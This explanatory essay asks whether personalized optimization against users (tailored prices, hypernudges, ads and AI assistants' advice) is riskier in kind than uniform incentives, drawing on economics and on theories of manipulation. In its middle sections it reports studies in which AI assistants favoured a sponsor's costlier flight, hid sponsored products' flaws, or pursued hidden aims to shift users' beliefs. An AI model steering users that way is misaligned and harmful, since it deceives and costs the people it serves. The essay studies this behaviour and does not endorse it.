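# Is Personalized Optimization Against Users Riskier in Kind Than Uniform Incentives?

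## What is being compared

A business can treat everyone it deals with alike or treat each person differently. Cheap data has made it practical to tailor prices, advertisements, news feeds and the advice of AI assistants to the individual. Some critics hold that a system that chooses its offer person by person is riskier in kind than one that makes everyone the same offer. Others answer that a firm can overcharge or mislead the whole public at once, and that personal data only makes existing methods more effective.

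Suppose two shops sell the same kettle. One charges everyone the price on the shelf label. The other recognizes each customer through a loyalty app, estimates the most that customer would pay (their *willingness to pay*), and shows a price close to it. The first shop runs a *uniform scheme*, with one price, message, feed rule or design for everyone in the same situation. The second runs a *personalized scheme*, in which it uses data about each person to choose that person's price, message, feed or reply. Each shop is an *operator*, the business that deploys a system and sets its goal.

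The same contrast applies to more than prices. A charity can send one appeal to its whole mailing list or vary the wording based on what it knows about each reader. A news site can show every visitor the same top stories or rank stories by each visitor's past clicks. An AI assistant can apply one rule to everyone looking for a flight, such as listing the cheapest first, or adjust its advice to the income it infers from the conversation.

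A uniform price can change over time. Under *dynamic pricing*, the price moves with supply, demand or time, but everyone who looks at the same moment and place sees the same price. Buyers often cannot tell this from *personalized pricing*, which sets a person's price using personal data and which campaigners and many statutes call surveillance pricing. In *Personalised Pricing*, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) give the example of a traveller who returns to an airline's site and finds a higher fare. The plane may have filled up, or the airline may have noticed the earlier visit and raised the fare because it concluded that the traveller was serious about buying. Only the second would be personalized pricing.

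Advertising in AI assistants is harder to classify as personalized or uniform. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads in ChatGPT reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. According to Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026), the ads are based on the topic of the current conversation, not on past chats or stored memories. This rule looks uniform because two people who type the same question could see the same ad. But a question about debts or a diagnosis also reveals something about the person who types it, so tailoring ads to a query can draw on some of the same facts as tailoring them to a profile.

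### How a per-person system works

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, set out the mechanism for a news panel on Yahoo's front page. Their algorithm runs through the same cycle at every visit:

1. It collects facts about the visitor, such as past activity and stated age, and about the articles on offer.
2. It predicts from earlier visits how likely this visitor is to click on each article.
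3. It chooses the article with the highest predicted click rate plus an allowance for uncertainty, so that it sometimes tries an article it has little data on.
4. It observes the result, a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It gets no feedback on the articles it did not show.
5. It updates its predictions before the next visit.

The uniform version, which Li and colleagues call "context-free", ignores who the visitor is and learns which articles are popular. On a record of more than 33 million events, the personalized algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks. Both versions experiment on visitors, learn from their behaviour and maximize clicks. A personalized scheme differs from a uniform one in that its predictions depend on the individual.

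Commercial tools can run the same cycle to optimize for sales instead of clicks. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained documents from six firms that supply pricing and customer-profiling tools. Its *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025) found that these firms had at least 250 clients in total. Their tools can record mouse movements, abandoned carts and how far a shopper scrolls, and some can use this data to estimate price sensitivity. A retailer can then change the discount, the order of search results or the wording on the page, track the response and add it to the shopper's profile. In one of the FTC staff's illustrations, a shopper who picks fast delivery for infant formula is profiled as a rushed parent who may care less about price. Many of the illustrations are hypothetical, and some suppliers objected to their tools being described as a way to set individual prices, so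 the study is better evidence of what the tools can do than of how retailers use them.

### For users and against them

This cycle is not inherently hostile to users. If readers click on articles they are glad to have read, a system that maximizes clicks serves both the reader and the site. *Optimization against users* occurs when the operator's goal conflicts with the user's and the system serves the operator's goal in choosing what the user sees or pays.

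Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, built test cases of this kind. In the simplest, a simulated user asks an assistant to recommend a flight. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission on one of the two available flights, which costs nearly twice as much as the other. The company's instructions encourage the assistant to favour the sponsoring airline but do not require it to. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In other cases, the assistant could serve the company by hiding a sponsored product's flaw, or by sending the user to a paid service for a task it could have done itself.

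In the flight test, the operator gave the same instruction for every user, but the models' replies differed between users. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and to 49% of those whose messages suggested a disadvantaged one. An operator can therefore write a uniform rule and end up with a personalized scheme because a language model carries it out. In this test the difference worked against better-off users. Whether assistants also exploit weaknesses that users disclose is a separate question.

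Accounts differ on whether optimizing "against" users requires harming them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) draws on the legal duty of loyalty owed by people who act for others, such as trustees. On that view, a developer who optimizes an assistant for engagement has a conflict of interest with its users, which breaches the duty even if no harm follows. A narrower test is whether the system actually takes the operator's side when the operator's and users' interests diverge. This test is more useful for comparing schemes, because a uniform engagement target and a personalized one can involve the same conflict of interest but do very different amounts of damage.

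### Consumer surplus and the three degrees of price discrimination

Prices make the conflict easy to measure. *Consumer surplus* is what a good is worth to its buyers minus what they pay, so for a given purchase, each euro added to the price moves one euro from the buyer to the seller. *Price discrimination* means charging buyers different prices for the same good for reasons other than cost. If a riskier driver pays a higher insurance premium, the increase is not price discrimination to the extent that it covers a higher expected payout.

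The economist Arthur Pigou divided price discrimination into three degrees in 1920, and textbooks keep his labels, with a changed meaning for the second degree:

- In *first-degree* or perfect discrimination, the seller charges for each unit the most that its buyer would pay.
- In *second-degree* discrimination, the seller posts the same menu to everyone, the unit price varies with the quantity, and buyers sort themselves.
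- In *third-degree* discrimination, the seller sets different prices for groups it can tell apart, such as students and other adults.

The textbook chapter *Price Discrimination* uses an example of metro tickets that cost the seller €1.50 each. Alice would pay €9 for a first ticket, €7 for a second, €5 for a third and €3 for a fourth. Bruno would pay €6, €4 and €2 for his first three. The chapter gives the seller's profit under a single price, a menu and perfect discrimination; the other figures below follow from the same valuations.

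| Scheme | Best offer for the seller | Profit | Alice's surplus | Bruno's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price | €5 a ticket | €14 | €6 | €1 |
| Third degree | €7 a ticket for Alice, €4 for Bruno | €16 | €2 | €2 |
| Second degree | One ticket for €6 or four for €21, one offer per buyer | €19.50 | €3 | €0 |
| First degree | Four tickets for €24 to Alice, three for €12 to Bruno | €25.50 | €0 | €0 |

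Separate prices help Bruno and hurt Alice, and the two buyers' joint surplus falls from €7 to €4. The quantity menu leaves them only €3, even though it is uniform and the seller does not need to know which buyer is which. So a well-designed uniform offer can take more from buyers than a crude personalized one.

Online personalized pricing usually starts as third-degree discrimination, in which prices differ by group. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how it moves toward first-degree discrimination as sellers combine a buyer's neighbourhood, device, past purchases and arrival from a competitor's site to form smaller groups, whose members are willing to pay nearly the same price. *Personalized Pricing* (2025), an article in an antitrust journal, calls the move from fixed group prices to individual, automated ones a "qualitative shift". But a new way of setting prices need not produce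 a new kind of harm. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) accepts that a monopolist with perfect knowledge could take the entire consumer surplus. It adds that real sellers misjudge their customers and mostly face competitors, and that the limited research shows gains for some consumers and losses for others.

### Why operators want to personalize

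The operator's side of the comparison comes down to one inequality. Let x be an action the operator can take, such as a price or a choice of article, and let uᵢ(x) be the operator's payoff from user i under that action. Then

max over x of Σᵢ uᵢ(x) ≤ Σᵢ max over x of uᵢ(x).

The left side is the operator's total when it picks the one action that earns the most across all users together. The right side is its total when it picks the best action for each user separately. The inequality holds because the best common action earns no more from any given user than the best action for that user, and these comparisons can be added over all users. With the metro tickets, the best common price earns €14, while the best separate prices earn €11 from Alice and €5 from Bruno, or €16 in total. The quantity menu's €19.50 does not contradict the inequality, which compares schemes that draw on the same set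 of actions, because a menu is a richer action than a price per ticket.

An operator therefore never loses by personalizing, so long as its predictions are accurate and free and neither rivals nor users react, but these are large assumptions. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan described the two extremes in *Segmentation Problems* in 1998 and called a separate decision for every customer "clearly not practically feasible", because computing and carrying out so many strategies cost too much and estimates of individual customers were too rough. Cheaper computing and more detailed data have since weakened both objections, but an operator that mistakes Bruno for Alice still loses the sale.

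Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that sellers may also end up worse off if several of them use personal data to compete for the same price-sensitive customers. Users can resell, hide their data or go elsewhere. Amazon customers once found that DVD prices dropped when they deleted their cookies. After criticism, Amazon said it had only been testing prices, not fitting them to customers' demographic profiles, and refunded those affected. In a 2016 survey of 1,233 Dutch adults, 72% leaned toward a ban on personalized pricing.

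The inequality also doesn't determine the size of the gain. Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2019), in *Third-Degree Price Discrimination Versus Uniform Pricing*, proved that a single price can earn at least half the profit of separate group prices, however many groups there are, under two conditions. Valuations in every group must span the same range, and each group's profit must be a concave function of price, meaning that its curve never bends upward. Such a curve lies on or above the straight lines from its peak down to zero profit at either end, where the price equals the cost or the highest valuation. A price halfway between those ends is at least halfway up one of the lines, so it earns at least half the peak profit from every group. If either condition fails, the single price may earn an arbitrarily small share of what separate prices would, so the incentive to personalize is much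 stronger in some markets than in others.

The formula doesn't include users' welfare, since uᵢ(x) counts only what the operator gets. A higher total on the right-hand side could come from articles that readers value more or from prices that leave buyers nothing. A 2015 theorem that Bergemann and colleagues restate shows that, depending on how information splits a monopolist's market into groups, buyers' surplus can range from zero to all the value of efficient trade beyond the profit the monopolist would have made at a single price. Where the single price shuts out people who would have paid more than cost, buyers do better at the top of that range than under the uniform scheme.

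### Three readings of "categorically riskier"

The claim that personalization is categorically riskier can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

On the **every-case reading**, every personalized scheme is worse for users than the uniform scheme with the same goal and the same possible actions. One clear counterexample is enough to refute it. The reading also needs a measure of "worse", because separate ticket prices lowered the buyers' combined surplus but doubled Bruno's surplus.

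The **new-harm reading** holds that personalization makes possible some harm that no uniform scheme can cause. It requires a mechanism and can be true even if most personalized schemes are benign. One candidate from the FTC draft is a hotel that charges a guest more because its data suggest that the guest is travelling to a funeral. A hotel that charged everyone the same high price might take as much money from the mourner, but it could not single the mourner out. Reasonable people disagree about whether being singled out is a harm beyond the lost money.

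On the **rule reading**, personalization is worse than uniform incentives often enough, and by a large enough margin, to justify a rule covering all of it, much as a speed limit covers fast drivers who would have arrived safely. Some laws on personalized prices already take this approach. Defenders of this reading need evidence about personalization's typical effects, the useful schemes a rule would block, and whether regulators could find the harmful cases by other means.

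One of these readings can be true while another is false. A single personalized discount that leaves users better off refutes the every-case reading but not the new-harm or rule readings. A new kind of harm that occurred in one transaction in a million would confirm the new-harm reading but give a legislator little reason to act. A rule could be justified even if personalization caused only familiar harms, provided it caused them more often or made them harder to detect.

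## The view that personalization is a difference in kind

The case for a difference in kind comes mainly from lawyers and philosophers. In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the term "market manipulation" for the ways firms profit from biases that buyers share, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) argued that firms that deal with customers through screens can go further, because they can discover how each customer fails to act in their own interest and use that knowledge.

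*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) describes a personalized form of the *nudge*. A nudge is a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably shifts their behaviour without ruling out any option or greatly changing the incentives. For example, a cafeteria may put certain dishes at eye level for every diner. A *hypernudge* uses correlations in large datasets to rearrange the setting for one person, and keeps rearranging it as new data arrive. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that such steering is wrong because it takes people's decisions out of their own hands. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights campaign group, calls such pricing a "bitter fruit" of the "poisonous tree" of data harvesting.

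These writers don't need the every-case reading, and Calo rejects it. He says it would be strange to penalize a website for adjusting to a visitor's language or eyesight, and he wants regulators to step in only where the firm's incentives and the customer's clearly diverge. That leaves the new-harm and rule readings. The literature contains five arguments for one or the other, and a reader can accept some without the rest.

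### A uniform scheme loses customers

Calo observes that when a retailer has to change its website for everyone at once, every change loses it some customers, because no design suits them all. The argument assumes that people differ in what sways them and what puts them off, that a firm with a single design has to take the losses along with the gains, and that a firm able to tell its customers apart can avoid those losses.

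Suppose a shop with 100 customers considers adding a countdown timer to its checkout page. Thirty of them hurry and bring in €3 more profit each. The timer irritates the other 70, who bring in €2 less each. The shop would gain €90 and lose €140 by showing the timer to everyone, so it drops the idea. But if it can show the timer to only the 30 who hurry, it gains the €90 without the loss.

However, the restraint works only on tactics that put enough people off. With these amounts, a uniform timer is profitable if more than 40% of customers fall for it. A $9.99 price drives almost nobody away. When a uniform tactic is profitable, it also reaches people whom a targeted one would have spared. If 50 customers hurried and 50 were irritated, the shop would show all 100 the timer and make €50.

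A defender can reply that the common biases are only a small share of those that firms could exploit. Psychologists have documented a few dozen, but Calo expects firms that mine purchase records to find thousands, some of which appear only at certain times or among certain buyers. Many of these would presumably be too rare for a uniform design to exploit profitably. Competition may not protect buyers, since Hanson and Kysar thought that firms that refuse to exploit biases could lose out to firms that do.

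If the argument is sound, it supports the rule reading, because personalization makes exploitation profitable more often. It doesn't establish a new harm, because a badly run shop that treats all customers alike could show the same timer to the same 30 people and lose money doing it. Everything the argument relies on can be measured, including how many people a tactic sways, how many it repels and how well the firm can tell the two groups apart.

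### A personalized scheme can find one person's weakness

A *vulnerability* is a trait or circumstance that makes a person easier to steer against their interest, such as distress or lack of money. Calo's version of this argument starts from the premise that everyone has biases but not the same ones, or not to the same degree. He adds that records of behaviour reveal when a given person slips, and that a firm which controls both the screen and the timing of its offers can use what it finds. The procedure he anticipates runs roughly as follows:

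1. The firm models how a typical customer, or this particular customer, behaves in a given situation.
2. It searches its transactions for departures from the model that made it money.
3. It identifies the circumstances that went with them, such as the hour, the place or the background colour of the page.
4. It waits for those circumstances to recur and makes its offer then.

Calo first considers measuring departures from *rational* behaviour but concedes that this is probably infeasible, because a risky investment may be sensible for a young buyer and foolish for an old one. Typical behaviour is an easier baseline. A firm also doesn't need to know why a bias exists to profit from it, as in Calo's invented example of customers who pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut.

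Researchers had already built some of the parts when Calo wrote. Maurits Kaptein and colleagues developed *persuasion profiling*, in which an advertiser learns which kind of appeal moves a person and rewrites the ad to match. Someone who tends to follow others sees a "best selling" toothpaste, while someone who fears missing out reads that it is available "while supplies last". John Hauser, Glen Urban and colleagues tested *morphing*, in which a website changes its layout to fit a visitor's style of thinking. Calo points out that they measured success by the likelihood of a sale, although a site that suits its visitor may simply be a better site.

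There is less evidence that firms use such tools on real weaknesses. Susser and colleagues discuss a 2017 Australian newspaper report on a leaked Facebook document. According to the newspaper, the company could tell from posts and photos when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook replied that the work was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target ads. The episode is decent evidence that a platform could detect such moods, but much weaker evidence that anyone sold advertising based on them.

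Calo argues that online firms can combine a salesperson's attention to the individual with the reach of mass advertising, a combination he calls the "systemization of the personal". A sceptic might object that skilled salespeople have always read a customer's watch and way of talking, and that unscrupulous ones have always looked for weaknesses. Calo replies that a salesperson knows little about a stranger, cannot redesign the shop for each visitor and can serve only so many people, while mass advertising reaches millions but does not adapt to each person. He is cautious about how much this proves, and writes at one point that the new practice may simply *feel* different enough to justify intervention.

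The objection also seems weaker than it looks because a salesperson who sizes up each customer is running a personalized scheme by hand. The comparison shows that personalization is old, but not that it is like a price on a shelf label. It does challenge the rule reading, since anyone who wants a rule against software that profiles customers has to explain why a shop assistant may still do the same. The obvious explanation is scale, which is a matter of degree.

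The argument best supports a limited form of the new-harm reading. A doughnut shop that texts the whole town at ten in the evening will catch some dieters at their worst moment, but only by luck. A shop that tracks one dieter can time its texts to that person's worst moments, so it can produce the same harm reliably. Whether real systems can do this depends on how well they detect weaknesses and on whether tailored messages work better than generic ones. Persuasion experiments can test the latter.

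### Nobody sees what others see

People judge an offer partly by comparing it with what others get. Their complaints accumulate when they concern the same thing, and a journalist who finds a fault in one copy of a uniform product has found it in every copy. Under a personalized scheme, each person gets something different and usually isn't told so. These premises imply that the ordinary checks on a bad offer stop working.

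Calo describes this from the customer's side. A customer can't tell whether the shop quoted her neighbour the same price, or whether she would have paid less using another browser. A man who records a parent's death on a social network can't tell whether the father-and-son advertisements that follow are a coincidence. Customers who suspect something may spend time and money disguising themselves, and Calo counts this as a cost even for those who end up paying the normal price.

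Uniform designs can be hidden too, and Calo gives two examples. Researchers reported that a new style of progress bar on Apple computers made waits seem about 11% shorter. Apple also reportedly enlarged the iPhone's signal bars after complaints about coverage, so that one new bar looked about as big as two old ones. Every user could see these designs, but probably few noticed their effect. People also sometimes discover personalized schemes. Amazon's customers noticed that its DVD prices varied, and the *Wall Street Journal* later found other companies changing prices and offers from one user to the next. Online shopping also gives buyers new ways to check prices, such as scanning a barcode in a shop to see what rivals charge.

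But the iPhone case also illustrates the defender's point that personalization is harder to expose. A technology site could expose the signal bars by comparing one old screen with one new one, because every phone displayed the same thing. An investigator can expose a personalized price only by posing as many different shoppers, ruling out ordinary changes in supply and demand, and guessing which facts about the shoppers mattered. This takes longer, and the result is less certain.

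This argument belongs with the rule reading because it concerns how easily familiar harms escape notice. It is the easiest of the five to test, since auditors can count how many such schemes they uncover and how much that costs. It is as much an argument against secrecy as against tailoring. A shop that published every price it charged, with the reasons, would still be personalizing, but its customers could freely compare prices.

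### The system adapts when a person resists

Advertisers have long known that people tune out a message they see too often. A fixed design therefore gives people a chance to learn, and someone who has fallen for one fake deadline may ignore the next. Yeung's hypernudge removes that chance. If a shopper scrolls past the "best selling" label, the system records the failure and tries a scarcity message, and if that fails, it tries again at another hour. The argument's premises are that the system observes each refusal, that it has other approaches to try, and that at least one will work.

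Withholding personal information may not help a person much. Calo describes *disclosure ratcheting*, in which a firm uses one bias to obtain a personal fact and then uses that fact to obtain more. In experiments, people admitted to more drug use and cheating on a website that looked casual, and they were more willing to answer a computer's personal questions if it first displayed information about itself. Yeung adds, and Susser and colleagues emphasize, that operators use patterns from the whole population to refine what each person sees. A newcomer who has revealed almost nothing still faces a system that uses data from many similar people.

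But a system can adapt without personalizing, as Yahoo's "context-free" news algorithm did. Firms routinely show two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and keep whichever sells more. In this way, a uniform scheme can become more manipulative over time without storing user profiles.

The reply is that a uniform scheme adapts to readers as a group. If one reader learns to ignore a headline style that everyone else still clicks on, the system has no reason to change, and that reader is no longer influenced by it. A personalized system would try something else on that reader. No uniform scheme can do that, so the argument supports the view that personalization creates a new kind of harm, provided the attempts succeed often enough to matter.

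Whether that proviso holds is a factual question that the theory doesn't settle. The system could run out of approaches before the person gets tired of refusing. The researchers who studied morphing had to ask whether changing a page repeatedly was worthwhile. A system that responds to refusals can also send fewer notifications, if annoyed customers cost the operator more than persistence earns. Long studies of the same users could show which happens more often, but a study of a single exposure to a tailored message could not.

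### Being steered through knowledge of oneself

The last argument does not depend on customers losing money. Susser and colleagues distinguish three kinds of influence. *Persuasion*, in their narrow sense, openly offers a person reasons or incentives. *Coercion* removes every acceptable option but one, though its victim still understands what is happening. *Manipulation* is hidden influence on how someone decides, and its victims act without knowing whose purposes they are serving.

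Susser and colleagues' central example is a martini drinker who has reluctantly decided to stay in and drink. Friends who know that she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is sure to see them, and she changes her mind. Her new decision is better by her own standards, but Susser and colleagues still say that her friends manipulated her. They argue that people have an interest in acting for reasons they can recognize as their own, that hidden influence defeats this interest, and that the loss is a harm whatever the outcome. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own flat even though a decorator might do it better.

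Calo reaches a similar conclusion with fewer philosophical commitments. He thinks the idea of autonomy is too contested to guide regulation, so he defines it for consumers as the capacity to act in their own interest. A firm that deliberately causes a moment of weakness temporarily takes away that capacity. His account applies only when the consumer's interests suffer, so it would not fault the martini drinker's friends.

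The stronger version faces several objections. In the abstract of an essay, reproduced by The Living Library, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that nobody can avoid influencing choices, since customs, traditions and even the weather nudge people, and that abstractions such as autonomy and dignity can cause serious confusion. Susser and colleagues reply that people expect their surroundings to shape them but do not expect a stranger to meddle on purpose. In their view, an influence is hidden when it violates the ordinary assumptions people rely on. Smokers, for example, can guess why a health warning is on the packet, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that alcohol companies had paid officials to put it there.

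A different objection is that personal knowledge also helps people. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes an AI model trained on averaged ratings. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, the model learns to be direct and serves the minority badly. Gârbacea argues that adapting to individuals respects their autonomy, whereas treating everyone alike imposes the majority's taste. Gârbacea counts manipulation among the dangers of personalization but thinks fixed safety limits can contain it. Calo could accept most of this. He sees no harm in a hotel chain remembering that a guest needs a hypoallergenic pillow, and objects only when the firm uses personal knowledge against the guest.

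Susser and colleagues' own account poses the most awkward problem for the difference-in-kind view. They hold that hiddenness is the only necessary condition of manipulation, so hidden influence that targets nobody still counts. They call targeting "an exacerbating condition" that makes manipulation more effective. They judge Uber's demand maps manipulative because the maps mixed current demand with predictions, which would mislead drivers even if they all saw the same map. They do not object to Uber's messages urging drivers to reach an arbitrary earnings goal, which were neither hidden nor much targeted, but say that similar messages secretly timed to a driver's unpaid bills would be worrying. Their account therefore supports a difference of degree. It also implies that a tailored price might not be manipulative if it came with an honest explanation.

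Experiments can test whether targeting makes hidden influence stronger. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI assistant for everyday advice. They separately varied whether the assistant had a hidden aim, whether that aim was harmful, and whether it could draw on the person's profile, and they measured beliefs before and after. The results of existing automated tests for manipulative tactics did not correspond to how far people's beliefs moved, so a conversation can look manipulative and change little. Susser and colleagues would not excuse such an attempt, because they condemn practices that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate, even when a particular attempt fails.

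Calo's account of privacy provides a firmer basis for a new kind of harm, because it suggests why singling out a mourner for a higher hotel price might be wrong in itself. Calo imagines a similar case, in which a florist charges a customer more after learning that she has just fought with her spouse. On his account, she is injured not only by losing money but also by having information about her used against her in a way she didn't expect. If that is a real wrong, the new-harm reading is true almost by definition.

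But this wrong may not be unique to personalization. A florist who sold news of the quarrel to a gossip site would commit the same wrong without changing any prices, and in Schwartz's image of the poisonous tree, too, the problem starts with the collection of data. Surveys can show how many people would resent the florist's price, but not whether the customer has been wronged if she never finds out and would happily have paid more.

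## The view that personalization is only a matter of degree

Economists who doubt the difference in kind point out that sellers also use uniform prices to make money from buyers. Uniform pricing isn't an old custom either. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius recall that the American department store J.C. Penney, founded in 1902, introduced low fixed prices when haggling was normal. A seller with one price picks the most profitable one, which is often too high for some people who would have paid more than the good costs to make. Student tickets and cheaper medicines for developing countries let some of those people buy.

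Public opinion only loosely follows the line between uniform and personalized prices. In a second survey, of 1,202 Dutch adults, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked about fifteen pricing practices. Respondents clearly accepted only three: supermarket discounts for loyalty-card holders, student discounts and quantity discounts on soft drinks. They rejected hotel prices that depend on the brand of the guest's computer, but they also rejected two dynamic pricing practices that are not personalized: fares that rise as a plane fills up and higher prices for holiday homes during school holidays.

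### One market, many outcomes

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) provides the main theoretical support for this view. Its theorem, mentioned earlier, shows how much buyers' surplus can vary with the way a monopolist's market is divided. The theorem covers every possible division, provided that the monopolist charges each group the most profitable price for that group.

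*Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a small market that shows how wide the range is. Buyers value a good at €1, €2 or €3, in equal shares, and it costs nothing to make. If there are 18 buyers, six at each value, a uniform price of €1 or €3 would earn €18 and a price of €2 would earn €24, so the seller charges €2. Its profit is 4/3 of a euro per buyer. The six buyers who value the good at €3 gain €1 each, so consumer surplus is €6, or 1/3 of a euro per buyer. The six who value it at €1 go without, although serving them would cost nothing.

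With perfect personalization, the seller sells to all 18 buyers and charges each the most they would pay. Profit rises to €36, or €2 per buyer, and consumer surplus falls to zero.

A different division is much kinder. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris's 2013 draft gives a recipe for it. Put as many buyers as possible into a group from which the seller would earn the same at any price that matches some member's value. When the buyers with one value run out, start a new group with the rest. In this market the recipe produces three groups:

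| Group | Share of all buyers | Value €1 | Value €2 | Value €3 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 (12 buyers) | 1/2 (6) | 1/6 (2) | 1/3 (4) | €1 |
| B | 1/6 (3 buyers) | 0 | 1/3 (1) | 2/3 (2) | €2 |
| C | 1/6 (3 buyers) | 0 | 1 (3) | 0 | €2 |

In group A the seller earns €12 by selling to all twelve people at €1, to six at €2 or to four at €3. In group B it earns €6 at either €2 or €3. If it always chooses the lowest of these equally profitable prices, its total profit is €24, the same as with the uniform price. But all 18 people now buy, nobody pays more than the uniform price, and consumer surplus doubles to €12, or 2/3 of a euro per buyer.

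The extra surplus goes to the six people in group A who value the good at €2 or €3. They pay only €1 because the seller has grouped them with people who would not pay more. The six newcomers pay exactly what the good is worth to them, so they gain nothing from buying it.

The seller could also settle the ties the other way and charge €3 in groups A and B. It would still earn €24, but only nine people would buy, and consumer surplus would be zero. Personalization can therefore either double consumer surplus or eliminate it, even with the same data, groups and profit.

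The theorem gives the exact limits. Let w be the total value created when everyone who values the good above its cost receives it, and let π\* be the profit from the best uniform price. Some division of the market produces consumer surplus u and profit π exactly when

u ≥ 0, π ≥ π\*, and u + π ≤ w.

These limits are hard to avoid, because buyers can refuse a bad offer, the seller can ignore its data and charge everyone the old price, and the two sides cannot share more value than the trade creates. Surprisingly, nothing else restricts the outcome. The theorem still holds, but Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found a mistake in the supporting claim that a single group for each price is always enough. That claim fails when the buyers at two different prices have the same mix of values, because the seller then cannot tell the groups apart under the original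 definition.

The example refutes the every-case reading, at least in theory, because it includes a personalized scheme that leaves every buyer at least as well off as the uniform one. It doesn't show that such schemes are common. Pigou analysed a case with two groups, straight-line demand and a uniform price at which both groups buy. In that case, charging the groups separate prices leaves total sales unchanged but moves some units from people who value them more to people who value them less, so total value falls.

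Buyers as a whole can also lose under every possible division of the market. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2024), in *Screening and Segmenting*, study a monopolist that offers several qualities at different prices. A customer for the premium version can always trade down, so a good basic version forces the seller to charge less for the premium one. Dividing the market changes the quality of the basic version the seller offers each group. Under mild conditions, if demand is more sensitive to price than a threshold that depends on production costs, every division reduces total consumer surplus compared with offering everyone the same menu. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang still advise against blanket restrictions, because some divisions help buyers in other markets.

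### What competition changes

Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, studied two competing firms, whose customers can switch sellers, unlike a monopolist's. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, set out a simple version of the model. A street has a shop at each end and buyers spread evenly along it. Walking the whole street costs a buyer the equivalent of €1, and the goods cost nothing to make. Distance can also represent taste, with each buyer preferring the product closer to their own.

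If each shop must charge everyone the same, both charge €1. Either could cut its price to attract people from the far half of the street, but it would have to give the same cut to its neighbours, who were coming anyway. With personalized prices, it can offer the cut only to the people from the far half. Suppose a buyer lives a fifth of the way along from the left-hand shop. The right-hand shop will offer her the good for free rather than lose her, but avoiding the longer walk is worth €0.60 to her. The left-hand shop can therefore charge her at most €0.60.

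Prices now run from €1 at the ends of the street to zero in the middle, with an average of €0.50. The shops' combined profit halves, and no buyer pays more than before. Both shops still personalize their prices. Thisse and Vives found that price discrimination was the only equilibrium, even though profits may be higher under uniform pricing. This reverses the monopoly result, in which a seller with perfect knowledge of buyers left them with no surplus.

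The result depends on how tastes are spread. If more buyers have tastes near the middle, the shops compete harder for them and the uniform price drops below €1. The personalized prices don't change, so people at the ends, who strongly prefer one product, pay more under personalized pricing than under a uniform price.

Rhodes and Zhou extended the model to any number of firms and to markets in which some people buy nothing. Under personalized pricing, a buyer does as well as if she had bought her second-favourite product at cost, because that is the best offer a rival can make. Under uniform pricing, she gets her favourite at a common price above cost. If everyone buys even under uniform prices and strong preferences are rarer than weak ones, personalized pricing lowers profits and benefits buyers overall.

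When many people stay out of the market, the effect can reverse. Some consumers then value only one product above its cost, so no rival can profitably win them over and the seller takes their whole surplus. Rhodes and Zhou simulated two firms under several distributions of tastes. Consumers as a group began to lose from personalization when about 18% of them bought nothing at the uniform price under one distribution, and about 24% and 29% under two others. More rivals help, but consumers lost in one simulation unless there were at least seven firms, while three were enough in another.

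Buyers can fare worst when only some firms have the data. Suppose that on the same street only the left-hand shop can personalize, and that it sees its rival's price before setting its own. The right-hand shop does best by charging €0.50, and the left-hand shop then wins three quarters of the street. A quarter of all buyers go to the left-hand shop even though it is further away, because it offers them a special price. Buyers next door to the left-hand shop pay €1.50, more than they would if both shops personalized or neither did.

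On this street, buyers as a whole still do better than under uniform prices. But in Rhodes and Zhou's simulations with other distributions, consumer surplus was lowest in the mixed case when production costs were low and most people bought. Firms with data poached customers who would have been happier with a rival's product. This reduced the total value of the trade, and the industry kept a larger share of what remained. Rhodes and Zhou conclude that buyers may gain if a regulator makes a data-rich firm share its data or stops it from personalizing. On their account, the harm comes from unequal access to data, and letting every firm personalize can sometimes remove it.

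### Buyers who choose their own groups

Sellers, or others acting for them, sort buyers into groups, but buyers can influence the sorting by deleting accounts, shopping without logging in or appearing to be somewhere else. The online game shop Steam sets its prices by region, and some customers use software that hides their location to get the lower prices charged in poorer countries.

Haghpanah and Siegel (2022), in *A Theory of Stable Market Segmentations*, treat market segmentation as a problem of coalitions. They call a division of the market stable if, for any alternative that would change what buyers get, at least one existing group objects to being broken up. Stable divisions always exist, everyone buys under them, and no alternative makes all buyers better off. However, they may not maximize buyers' average surplus.

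In a May 2026 revision of their paper, Kuang and colleagues let buyers act separately. Each buyer chooses a group, and the seller sets prices after seeing the mix of values in each group. They show that if switching is free and no buyer can gain by moving, the seller earns the same profit as under a uniform price and no buyer is worse off. In the market of 18 buyers, consumer surplus is between €6 and €12.

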